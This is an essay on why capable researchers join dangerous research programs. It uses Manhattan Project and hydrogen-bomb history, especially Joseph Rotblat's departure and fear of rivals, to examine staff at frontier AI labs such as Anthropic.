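# Why capable researchers join dangerous programs, and what it means for AI labs

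## What the question is and what evidence there is

Since the First World War, governments and companies have recruited scientists to research that could kill people in very large numbers, and historians know of few who refused. *Scientists and War* (Crowley, 2004) reports a lecture in which the historian Daniel Kevles discussed three professions in turn. Chemists made poison gas from 1915, physicists built the atomic bomb, and biologists after September 2001 had to consider that terrorists might use published work on disease. Such work in biology is dual-use research, which has peaceful value but produces results that people can also use to do serious harm. The term "dangerous program" is wider. It means an organised research effort that informed people inside or outside it believe could cause deaths on a very large scale if it succeeded. The term does not imply that those people are right,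 or that joining is wrong.

Artificial intelligence has brought the question back, because some of the loudest warnings come from the people building it. A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In 2023 the heads of those three companies signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported that in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, a team leader there put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and another wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement,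 the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. The companies have meanwhile continued capability work, which is research on making AI models more able, as distinct from making them safe. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people at the labs would build something they think could destroy the world.

Many AI researchers think the danger is remote. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind today's AI and now has his own company, says in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The question of why researchers would build something they consider dangerous applies only to those who believe the warning, and some critics doubt that the companies do. VandeHei and Allen report the suspicion that Anthropic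 and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to encourage regulation that would benefit them.

Two pieces of evidence count against that suspicion, though neither settles it. Marcus (2026) dismisses the extinction forecasts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but he accepts that people at some of these companies hold them sincerely and that many have found justifications for carrying on. He has no motive to flatter the companies. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, which is when the shares promised to him would have become his own, so his warning cost him money. This is evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about the colleagues who stayed.

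### Three decisions

"Joining" covers three decisions that people make at different times and often for different reasons. The first is whether to enter a program. The second is whether to stay if the circumstances that made entry seem right change, and scientists sometimes stay without noticing that they had a choice. The third, which can come at any point, is whether to object or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and objecting from within it "voice", and these are now the usual terms.

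The physicist Victor Weisskopf described all three in a 1991 memoir that *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes at length. He joined the American atomic bomb project because he could not imagine refusing an offer to work with the best people in the country, and because he felt he owed something to the nation that had taken him in as a refugee. His misgivings then faded in the daily work, and finishing the task became the driving force. When Germany surrendered, the idea of quitting "did not even cross my mind." A single answer to why Weisskopf built the bomb would explain only why he joined, why he kept working, or why he did not consider quitting.

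Separating the decisions also clears up a complaint historians make about his generation. American Scientist's *An Ethical Evolution* (2015), the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin's review of Bridger's later book, notes that the bomb's makers typically said they had acted to deter Hitler, and that this justification does not fit the outcome, since the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. Fear of a German bomb can explain why a physicist went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, in 1943, but not why he was still working there in July 1945.

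Exit and voice can also occur separately. In the summer of 1945, some of the project's scientists petitioned for a demonstration of the bomb before any attack on a city, which was voice without exit. Bridger describes how the chemist George Kistiakowsky quietly resigned as a government adviser two decades later, during the Vietnam War, and kept out of public protest, which was nearly the reverse. Coxon used both at once. Researchers who turn down the first approach, or never apply, do none of this in public and are the hardest to find afterwards.

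These decisions also mean little unless a person knows what the work is for. According to *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, more than 600,000 people worked on the atomic bomb by some estimates, and the great majority had no idea of its aim. The army relied on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for his or her own task. James Forde, who cleaned test tubes in a laboratory at Columbia University, found out from a newspaper headline after the first bomb fell. His case shows how a government can staff a dangerous program, but not why people knowingly join one. Hardly anyone at a frontier AI lab can be in Forde's position, given the public statements the heads of the companies have signed.

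### The programs

Eight programs and controversies supply most of the evidence.

- Manhattan Project, 1942–1946: the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs.
- Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952: American physicists argued over whether to develop a far more powerful weapon, and then a number of them developed it.
- Biopreparat, 1973 to the early 1990s: the Soviet Union ran a secret germ-weapons organisation behind a civilian front, having signed the treaty that banned such weapons.
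- Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976: molecular biologists declared a moratorium, an agreed temporary stop to a line of research, on certain experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms, and later replaced it with safety rules.
- Livermore and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), 1983–1993: physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California worked on President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles while scientists elsewhere boycotted its funding.
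- Project Maven, 2017–2018: Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone video for the US Defense Department, and the company decided not to renew it.
- Mirror life, from 2024: biologists, including some who had worked toward the goal, warned against making bacteria out of mirror-image versions of life's molecules.
- Frontier AI labs, from 2010: DeepMind, OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) all had founders who spoke of the dangers of the technology they meant to build.

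These programs do not fit the definition equally well. SDI's supporters saw a purely defensive system, while its critics, according to American Scientist, feared that a shield would make nuclear war look survivable and so more likely. The hazard of recombinant DNA was conjectural. Project Maven hardly qualifies, since software that picks out objects in drone video could not by itself kill on a very large scale. It is still relevant because the people who objected were engineers and AI researchers at a technology company, with careers much like those of staff at the frontier labs.

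The comparison with AI has a more general limit. Anyone who knows the aim of a weapons program knows that it exists to create the capacity to kill. At an AI lab, mass death would result from an accident or a customer's misuse, and no one's job is to cause it. In this respect, research on recombinant DNA and mirror life is closer to AI than work on the bomb is, although the bomb program is far better documented.

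### The evidence and how it misleads

Much of what we know about motives on the Manhattan Project comes from what participants wrote decades later. Memoirs are the only evidence for some decisions, and a passage like Weisskopf's is more credible because it is unflattering to its author. But memoirists also simplify their reasons. The best-known case is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the memoir he published some 40 years later, he says he left because Germany had evidently abandoned its bomb and he no longer had a reason to be there. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), Rotblat's biographer, Brown, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than that "moralistic account", though "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also points to papers that contradict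 parts of his story.

Documents from the time may also be unreliable, as the same case shows. According to Rotblat, the chief of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. If he remembered this correctly, a file from 1944 could contain a false reason for his departure, even though his memoir gives the true one in softened form.

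Oral histories, which are recorded interviews with participants, share the problem of unreliable memory, since interviewers usually arrive after the events have become famous and the witnesses have grown old. *Oral Histories Demonstrate The Limitations Of Memory*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, cites a recollection involving a train between the laboratory and the site of the first bomb test, where no trains ran. Interviewers have also tended to start with the most prominent people. One of the first big American efforts sent historians to Copenhagen in 1962 to question Niels Bohr, who was 77 and weak and died the day after the final session, according to *gathering the human stories of science* in Physics Today.

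Still, interviews can reach people who would never write a memoir, and Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, argues that they can correct the written record as well as add to it. In the collection that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History draws on, a reactor operator talked about the wages, as did a janitor at Oak Ridge, one of the project's factory sites. The physicist John Wheeler talked about adventure. That breadth is valuable, but a tally of reasons across the whole collection would mix people who knew about the bomb with people who did not, and would probably overstate the importance of pay to the physicists.

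There are so few refusers that people draw more from each one than a single case can support. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls Rotblat the only prominent scientist to leave before the bombings. *Anomalies from His Archive* calls him the only scientist to do so, which is a much bigger claim. A junior chemist who quit with the same doubts would have left no archive to search. With only one well-documented case, almost any feature of it can be mistaken for the cause. Rotblat was Polish, he talked politics with Bohr over the morning news, and his wife was trapped in occupied Poland. To learn what sets refusers apart, a historian would need to compare many of them with colleagues who had the same offer and took it.

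Ethnography, in which an observer spends months or years among the people under study, avoids some of these problems. An anthropologist who worked this way at Livermore in the 1980s could watch habits that nobody thinks to mention in an interview. But the observer needs permission and cannot enter classified buildings, and one laboratory may not resemble another. In addition, nearly everyone the observer meets there has chosen to stay.

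Surveys reach far more people and ask each the same question, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question, the median answer was around 50 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to who attends such events, and also to the changed wording, a different answer format and the two years between the surveys. The definition of a catastrophe matters as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely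 to become catastrophic within five years, but a financial loss above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that inside a lab, a risk estimate of "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A reader who takes it for a measured rate, like the failure rate of an aircraft, will think the speaker less rational than he is. Surveys of what people think of a danger also don't show what they would do with a job offer.

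Wage data are closer to behaviour, because records of pay and of moves between employers do not depend on anyone's memory or candour. But high pay usually comes with other advantages, such as better colleagues and equipment, so a researcher who moves to the highest-paying employer could be moving for any of these reasons. Isolating the effect of money would require a case in which pay changed and the other factors did not, and such cases are rare.

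A lever is an action by an employer, funder, government or group of colleagues meant to change what researchers agree to work on. The most useful evidence on levers comes from comparing what researchers worked on before and after the action. But other things usually change at the same time, and institutions may not fully carry out the changes they announce. After protests over the Vietnam War, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cut its official ties with a military laboratory, though informal connections survived, according to American Scientist. Counting the announcement as the result would overstate what the protesters achieved.

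Any kind of testimony can mislead if we assume that the reason a person gives for an action is what caused it. For example, a scientist may use the replaceability argument, the claim that refusing a job changes little because someone else will do it. Even if that forecast is correct, it may be why the scientist took the job, or the scientist may have adopted it later for comfort. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off their own moral standards while doing harm, which include this comforting use of the argument. The scientist would say the same thing in either case, so we can't tell which is true from the testimony alone.

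It helps more to look for moments when the stated reason disappeared and see whether the behaviour changed. Germany's surrender in May 1945 was such a moment. Many scientists at Los Alamos had named the German threat as their main motive, and almost all of them carried on. This shows that fear of Germany, however real at the start, was not needed to keep the work going. It does not prove that the fear had been a pretence, because most people on the project learned only after the war how little progress the Germans had made, and the war with Japan was still going. Some of the colleagues Rotblat asked about it told him that a quick end to that war would save many American lives.

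## Fear that a rival will build it first

Most of the refugee physicists who pressed for an American atomic bomb were afraid that Germany would build one first. If that fear motivated them, we would expect them to have joined when a German bomb looked likely and at least reconsidered when it no longer did.

### Why they joined

In 1939 the fear had a solid basis. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split the uranium atom, and their colleagues abroad assumed that those scientists saw the military possibilities. According to HistoryNet, the Allies also knew that Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States and had quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant for heavy water, a crucial ingredient of a uranium reactor.

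The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years, as Haydn Belfield recounts in his essay *Are you really in a race?*. But in August 1939 he got Albert Einstein to alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. Most of the émigré scientists who joined the bomb program shared one reason, the fear that Germany would get the weapon first. Makhijani (1995) writes in *“Always” the target?* that they joined "to a man" for this overarching reason, which slightly overstates the case. He includes Victor Weisskopf, whose memoir also gives the company of the best physicists in the country as a reason.

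Joseph Rotblat's case isolates this motive unusually well because nobody recruited him. Early in 1939, still in Poland, he found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and he worked out that a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he did not think scientists should make weapons of mass destruction. But he kept coming back to it because he thought German scientists might not have the same scruple.

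That August Rotblat put the question to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. He described the visit to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the rough calculations. He would not advise his former student, but he said that he himself would not do the work. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat then proposed research on a bomb to James Chadwick, who ran the physics department at Liverpool. He reasoned that if Hitler had the weapon, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. Rotblat started alone, before there was a project, a team or a deadline, so his decision has fewer possible explanations besides fear than that of a physicist who arrived at Los Alamos in 1944.

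### What the Germans were doing

Germany gave up the race in 1942. Belfield and Christian Ruhl date the decision to June in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the project's physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to matter in the war, and the rest of the arms industry needed the materials and workers. That same month, according to Makhijani, Roosevelt gave the American project a high priority. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History places the German decision a little later, by the end of the year, in *The Race for the Bomb*, and notes that research continued but never grew into an industrial program. Because research continued, the decision was hard to see from abroad, where a small program can look like a large, well-hidden one.

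German physicists, above all Werner Heisenberg, also worried increasingly that the Americans would build the bomb first, Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

American scientists, meanwhile, were close to panic. In 1942 they lobbied the government to find out what the Germans were doing, according to Vince Houghton's history of the intelligence effort, which Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues discuss in *Book Review Roundtable*. Houghton writes that the Americans believed the German project was significantly ahead of their own. In the summer of 1943, a year after Germany had decided against a crash program, the chemist Harold Urey urged General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, to warn the public of a possible atomic attack, but Groves ignored him.

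Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists under Groves who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In Italy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, two physicists told its members that, in their opinion, a German bomb would probably take at least ten years. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had put several leading physicists on the university faculty, and seized their papers. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one "in a reasonable time."

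Groves and other officials had repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no serious program, according to the political scientist Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the roundtable. He finds this understandable, because a false alarm did them little harm, while a missed German bomb could have lost them the war.

### Who was told, and who left

Sherwin says that Los Alamos did not hear about the Alsos findings until much later. Rotblat heard early because he was close to Chadwick, who by then headed the British mission in Washington, saw high-level intelligence, and visited Los Alamos from time to time.

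When Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, he saw how much money, labour and industry building the bomb took, even in a country whose resources the war had left intact. He thought it very unlikely that Germany could do the same while fighting on several fronts, but he kept working because he could not rule out a German shortcut. At one point Chadwick told him that Allied intelligence suspected a German plan to shower London with radioactive material, and asked him to check whether it was feasible. Rotblat calculated that it was completely unrealistic.

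In March, over dinner at the Chadwicks', Groves remarked that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that Groves had called this the "real purpose" of the bomb, but in the 1989 interview he remembered Groves calling it "one purpose", which is much less shocking. In both accounts he says the remark shocked him, but not that it was what finally made him leave.

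Rotblat said he made up his mind when Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. He placed the conversation in October 1944 and held to the date when Sherwin questioned it. The New York Review of Books published a different reconstruction, in which Groves presumably passed the Strasbourg findings to Chadwick, who told Rotblat. The Allies did not enter Strasbourg until November, so either Chadwick had an earlier source or Rotblat misdated the conversation by a few weeks.

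Chadwick warned Rotblat that leaving would cause unpleasantness with the Americans. Security officers then produced a thick dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. He could refute most of it by comparing dates, and the officer in charge conceded that it was worthless. But the order not to discuss his reasons stood and, according to The New York Review of Books, came with a threat of arrest. His colleagues therefore thought he was going home because he was worried about his wife, and did not learn from his departure that the German threat had gone.

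Rotblat later tried to explain why the others stayed. He could not ask them once he had announced his decision, so he relied on earlier conversations and some from long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity, the wish to see whether the theory would work. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later made this motive famous with the phrase "technically sweet". Others wanted a quick end to the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a personal stand would damage their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

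This is one man's classification of colleagues who had made the opposite choice, and his estimate of the majority is little more than an impression. But other testimony supports it. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman, asked late in life how he felt about his part, said that in the race against the clock he forgot to think about why he had joined.

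Colleagues who had not heard about Strasbourg could fear a German bomb only until Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, and Byers notes that scientists commonly knew Japan lacked the resources to build one. Those who then kept working to shorten the war with Japan may have had a good reason, but it was no longer the fear that a rival would build the bomb first.

### The reasons of the people in charge

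The officials who ran the project had different reasons. On May 5, 1943, the committee that oversaw it discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, reasoning that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani described the minutes to surviving scientists in 1995. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said he was amazed and had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, who had led the team that first isolated plutonium, recalled much the same.

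In March 1945 Groves recorded a conversation in which he and the under secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. He also thought that holding back would badly damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. That same month, Roosevelt's adviser James Byrnes warned the president that the project would face a relentless investigation if it failed.

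*The Race for the Bomb* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a weapon for first use. On this reading, Szilard wanted the bomb in 1939 and opposed its use in 1945 without changing his mind, because the project's aim had changed. Compartmentalization had kept him and most of his colleagues out of the discussions that changed it. Makhijani asks how many of them would have quit if they had known in 1943 that Japan was the likely target. He thinks we can't tell from the historical record, and he is probably right.

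### The dissent of 1945

Organised objection came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the scientists had largely solved their part of the problem and had more time to think than their colleagues at Los Alamos. The army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. Byers describes how they got round this by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where everyone else waited and talked.

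In June a seven-member committee led by the physicist James Franck, which included Szilard and Seaborg, sent the secretary of war a report arguing against a surprise attack on Japan. They believed it would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. They wanted a demonstration in an uninhabited place instead. They still feared a rival, but that fear was now a reason not to use the weapon, because they expected its use to create rivals. Arthur Compton, the director of the laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering memo that Byers thinks he wrote to weaken its effect. Compton also worried about hostile powers, but concluded that America should use its lead while it lasted. Four days later he, Oppenheimer and two other senior physicists advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

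Compton also had his staff polled. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) told Compton in July that he had given the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their people and collected the answers in envelopes. Ptak, a science bookseller who has written about the poll, says 150 out of about 250 responded.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
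| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

It is unclear how strongly the respondents favored restraint. Only 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb as it saw fit, but the largest group chose a "military demonstration in Japan," which could mean an explosion over open water or an attack on a naval base. Only 19 people, or 13 percent, voted against any military use in the war. The section chiefs also decided whom to ask, and about 100 of those they asked did not answer.

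The poll measures only opinion about how to use a bomb that already existed, among people who had gone on building it after Germany's defeat, because nobody asked them whether the work should stop. The same is true of the petition Szilard circulated that month. According to Belfield's essay, its 70 signers asked that the United States use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. They recalled that the original purpose had been defence against Germany, and warned that an uncontrolled arms race would leave American cities in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Byers quotes Szilard as hoping that many scientists would put their moral opposition on record, but the petition did not commit anyone to stop work.

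### When the rival justifies joining

A simple calculation makes it easier to see what the fear can justify. Joining a program to forestall a rival does more good than harm if

q × d × G > a × H

Here q is the chance that the rival program is real, d is how much one researcher's work reduces the rival's chance of winning, and G is the extra harm if the rival wins. On the other side, a is how much the researcher speeds up the weapon's arrival, and H is the harm from each unit of speed-up.

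Suppose, using invented figures and arbitrary units of harm, that d is 0.02, G is 100, a is 0.01 and H is 20. The benefit of joining is then 2 × q and the harm is 0.2, so joining is justified only if q is above 0.1. A researcher who thinks there is an even chance that the rival program is real (q = 0.5) should join, because the benefit is 1.0. If new evidence lowers q to 0.05, the benefit falls to 0.1 and the researcher should leave.

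The researcher's values and abilities are the same in both cases, so someone who joined for this reason in 1942 had to keep checking q and be ready to reconsider. At q = 0.5, joining without checking brings an expected net benefit of 0.8. A researcher who could first find out whether the rival was real would join only if it was, for an expected net benefit of half of 1.8, or 0.9. The information is therefore worth 0.1, even to someone who would be right to join without it.

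The calculation also shows where Rovner and the critics of the bomb disagree. Rovner writes that false alarms do little harm, which in effect sets H close to zero. Almost any q is then high enough, and there is little need to check it again. That may be a fair view of an intelligence budget, but Belfield counts a much greater harm. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade or so, and that the Soviet Union caught up within four years only by stealing the results. If so, the scientists also helped the next rival get the bomb sooner. But nobody knows how the Cold War would have gone without an earlier bomb, so any estimate of how much worse it made the world is guesswork.

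### Races that were not races

Belfield and Ruhl count the German bomb among several races that existed mainly in the minds of the people running them. Their other main example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles that could reach the United States, and that it might soon be able to destroy most of the American bomber force in a first strike. Intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, compared with about forty American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

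Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked secret papers on the Vietnam War, had worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. In his first summer there he put in 70-hour weeks, and he did not join the generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. His fear was sincere, but he was wrong about the facts. Researchers' willingness to make sacrifices is fair evidence that they believe they are in a race, but it is not evidence that the race is real.

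Belfield's essay adds the example of the Soviet germ-weapons program of the 1970s. President Nixon had announced the end of the American program in 1969, and his government did destroy the weapons. Soviet leaders still assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and they cheated at least partly for that reason.

There are two good replies to this charge. First, Belfield and Ruhl picked these cases because the fear turned out to be wrong, so the list cannot tell us how often such fears are wrong. Second, intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. On July 1, 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1951, and the Soviets tested one that August. Anyone who had learned from the German case to discount rivals would have been badly wrong about the Soviet Union.

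The other reply is that the scientists could not have ruled out a German bomb when they joined. Belfield and Ruhl themselves write that, with such limited intelligence, the scientists were "surely right" to push for the project in 1942. Timothy McDonnell, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that the United States could rule out a German bomb with confidence only after its armies reached the German scientists and laboratories. I see no good answer to this defence of joining. Einstein and Szilard later regretted their part, but that does not count against it, because their regret rested on facts they did not have in 1939. It is a much weaker defence of staying, because some people knew the facts by late 1944, though Groves controlled who heard them, and everybody knew them by May 1945.

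### The careful lab that must stay ahead

The same motive is central to the case for working at Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which a careful lab succeeds commercially and makes others compete on safety. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) puts the argument more harshly, summarising heads of AI companies as saying that they cannot stop the train but can race more safely than the competition.

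*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues against this position but first sets out the best case for it. In that case, commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and its example has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The case also includes a plan that CA23 infers from the company's conduct. Anthropic would race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 objects that the lead would probably be less than a month.

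The second rival in Belfield's argument is China. He reported that people concerned with AI risk already worried that China had few researchers working on AI safety and that an authoritarian government might misuse the technology. He did not deny either concern, but he feared that they would lead well-meaning people to support an all-out American effort against a Chinese one that might not exist.

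OpenAI and Google are openly building advanced AI, so, unlike in the German case, q is at or near 1. With the other numbers as before, joining is worthwhile if G, the extra harm if somebody else wins, is greater than 10. In 1942 hardly anyone on the Allied side doubted that a German atomic bomb would be very much worse than an Allied one. For AI, the size of G is in dispute. If advanced AI would escape a careful company's control as easily as a careless one's, it makes little difference who builds it. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, by worldspiritsockpuppet, pictures several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, though the race is no evidence that the horses are safe.

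Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published that November, he accepted that Anthropic's founders were sincere and its staff unusually altruistic, but he saw this as part of the problem. He argued that people who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so find it easier to justify compromises on safety.

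He describes Anthropic's strategy as changing in stages. At first the company was unsure whether to do capability work at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. As with the shift from deterrent to first use in the 1940s, there was no single day when an employee would obviously have had to reconsider taking part.

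Zarkesh's main point, which concerns G, is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because it justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever else might lead. Each employee has the same incentive, because thinking better of OpenAI would make their own work harder to defend. Zarkesh says he did not see the extent of his own "motivated reasoning" until he left. He also thinks the company underestimates a, the speed-up it causes. He argues that it has advanced the frontier itself, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

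OpenAI's leaders may be as untrustworthy as Anthropic's founders thought, even though the founders had an incentive to think so. Zarkesh himself notes that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run, moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work and brought in outside evaluators. He calls these meaningful sacrifices, and they fit badly with a company determined to lead no matter what. Other critics are less generous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

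Zarkesh offers one candidate for evidence that could lower G, as the Strasbourg papers lowered q. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs normally guard closely. It had no assurance that its competitors would follow, and Zarkesh takes this as a real gesture of good faith toward an agreed slowdown. He also admits that OpenAI may simply expect rules based on that measure to favor it. A rival's intentions are harder to verify than its laboratory work, and a researcher who wants to keep distrusting OpenAI can always find a reason.

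But people at an AI lab are in a better position to check than the physicists were. Rotblat learned from a well-placed friend that his reason for working had gone, and security officers then forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. Zarkesh changed his view of the competition over hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, including employees of other labs. He had most of them after he quit, but many of his former colleagues could have similar conversations while still working there.

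## Technical curiosity

Curiosity was the reason for staying that Joseph Rotblat heard most often from colleagues who remained at Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer gave the best-known account of this motive in April 1954, when a government board was deciding whether he was a security risk. According to the abridged transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), he testified that when scientists come across something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success.

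Oppenheimer was talking about the hydrogen bomb, and that weapon is the best test of his claim. In 1949 he and other senior scientists advised against a crash program to build it, at a time when nobody had a workable design. By the summer of 1951 there was a promising idea, and he supported the work. His remark suggests that the idea changed his mind. But the Soviet atomic test, an order from President Truman and the Korean War also fell in or just before those two years, and any of them could have changed minds even without the new idea.

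### Curiosity as a reason to enter

Curiosity helped the Manhattan Project recruit. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told candidates that the work was "more important than the discovery of electricity" and that he would explain it once they came. This almost always brought them, he recalled in an account quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The physicist Robert Christy joined because he found the research more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week in Chicago, but curiosity was not his only reason. He also said he would have followed Oppenheimer, his former teacher, more or less to the ends of the earth. Seaborg's recruits accepted before they knew what they would be making, so their choice is evidence that a mysterious problem attracted them, but not that they were willing to build a weapon for the pleasure of it.

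After the war, the same motive led many scientists to leave. The theoretical division at Los Alamos shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Hans Bethe, who had led the division, explains in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* (written in 1954, published in 1982) that most of his colleagues preferred pure research and teaching, and wanted to exchange ideas freely with other scientists at home and abroad.

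Few senior physicists came back to work on the hydrogen bomb, even though building it was among the hardest problems in applied physics. Kenneth Ford, who joined in 1950 as a 24-year-old graduate student, could name only three senior full-time recruits: John Wheeler, Edward Teller and Lothar Nordheim. In the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015), he writes that most of the others felt they had done their part, cared more about their teaching and research, or found the weapon unimportant or odious.

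Curiosity can also lead a researcher away from what a program needs. Teller proposed the hydrogen bomb in 1942 and kept returning to it during the war. Bethe writes that Teller declined to lead detailed calculations for the atomic bomb and preferred to spend long hours discussing alternative schemes. The laboratory brought in British scientists to do the work instead, including Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Bethe's account is not neutral, since he wrote it "in some anger" at a book that took Teller's side.

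### The advice of October 1949

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to respond with a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Eight of the nine members of this General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met on October 29 and 30 and unanimously opposed the program (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They also recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and stepping up work on atomic weapons for battlefield use, so they were not against nuclear weapons as such.

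Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their position depended partly on the Soviet response. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to build the weapon, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Fermi told the 1954 hearing that he had been prepared to go ahead "with considerable regret" if an attempt to outlaw the weapon failed.

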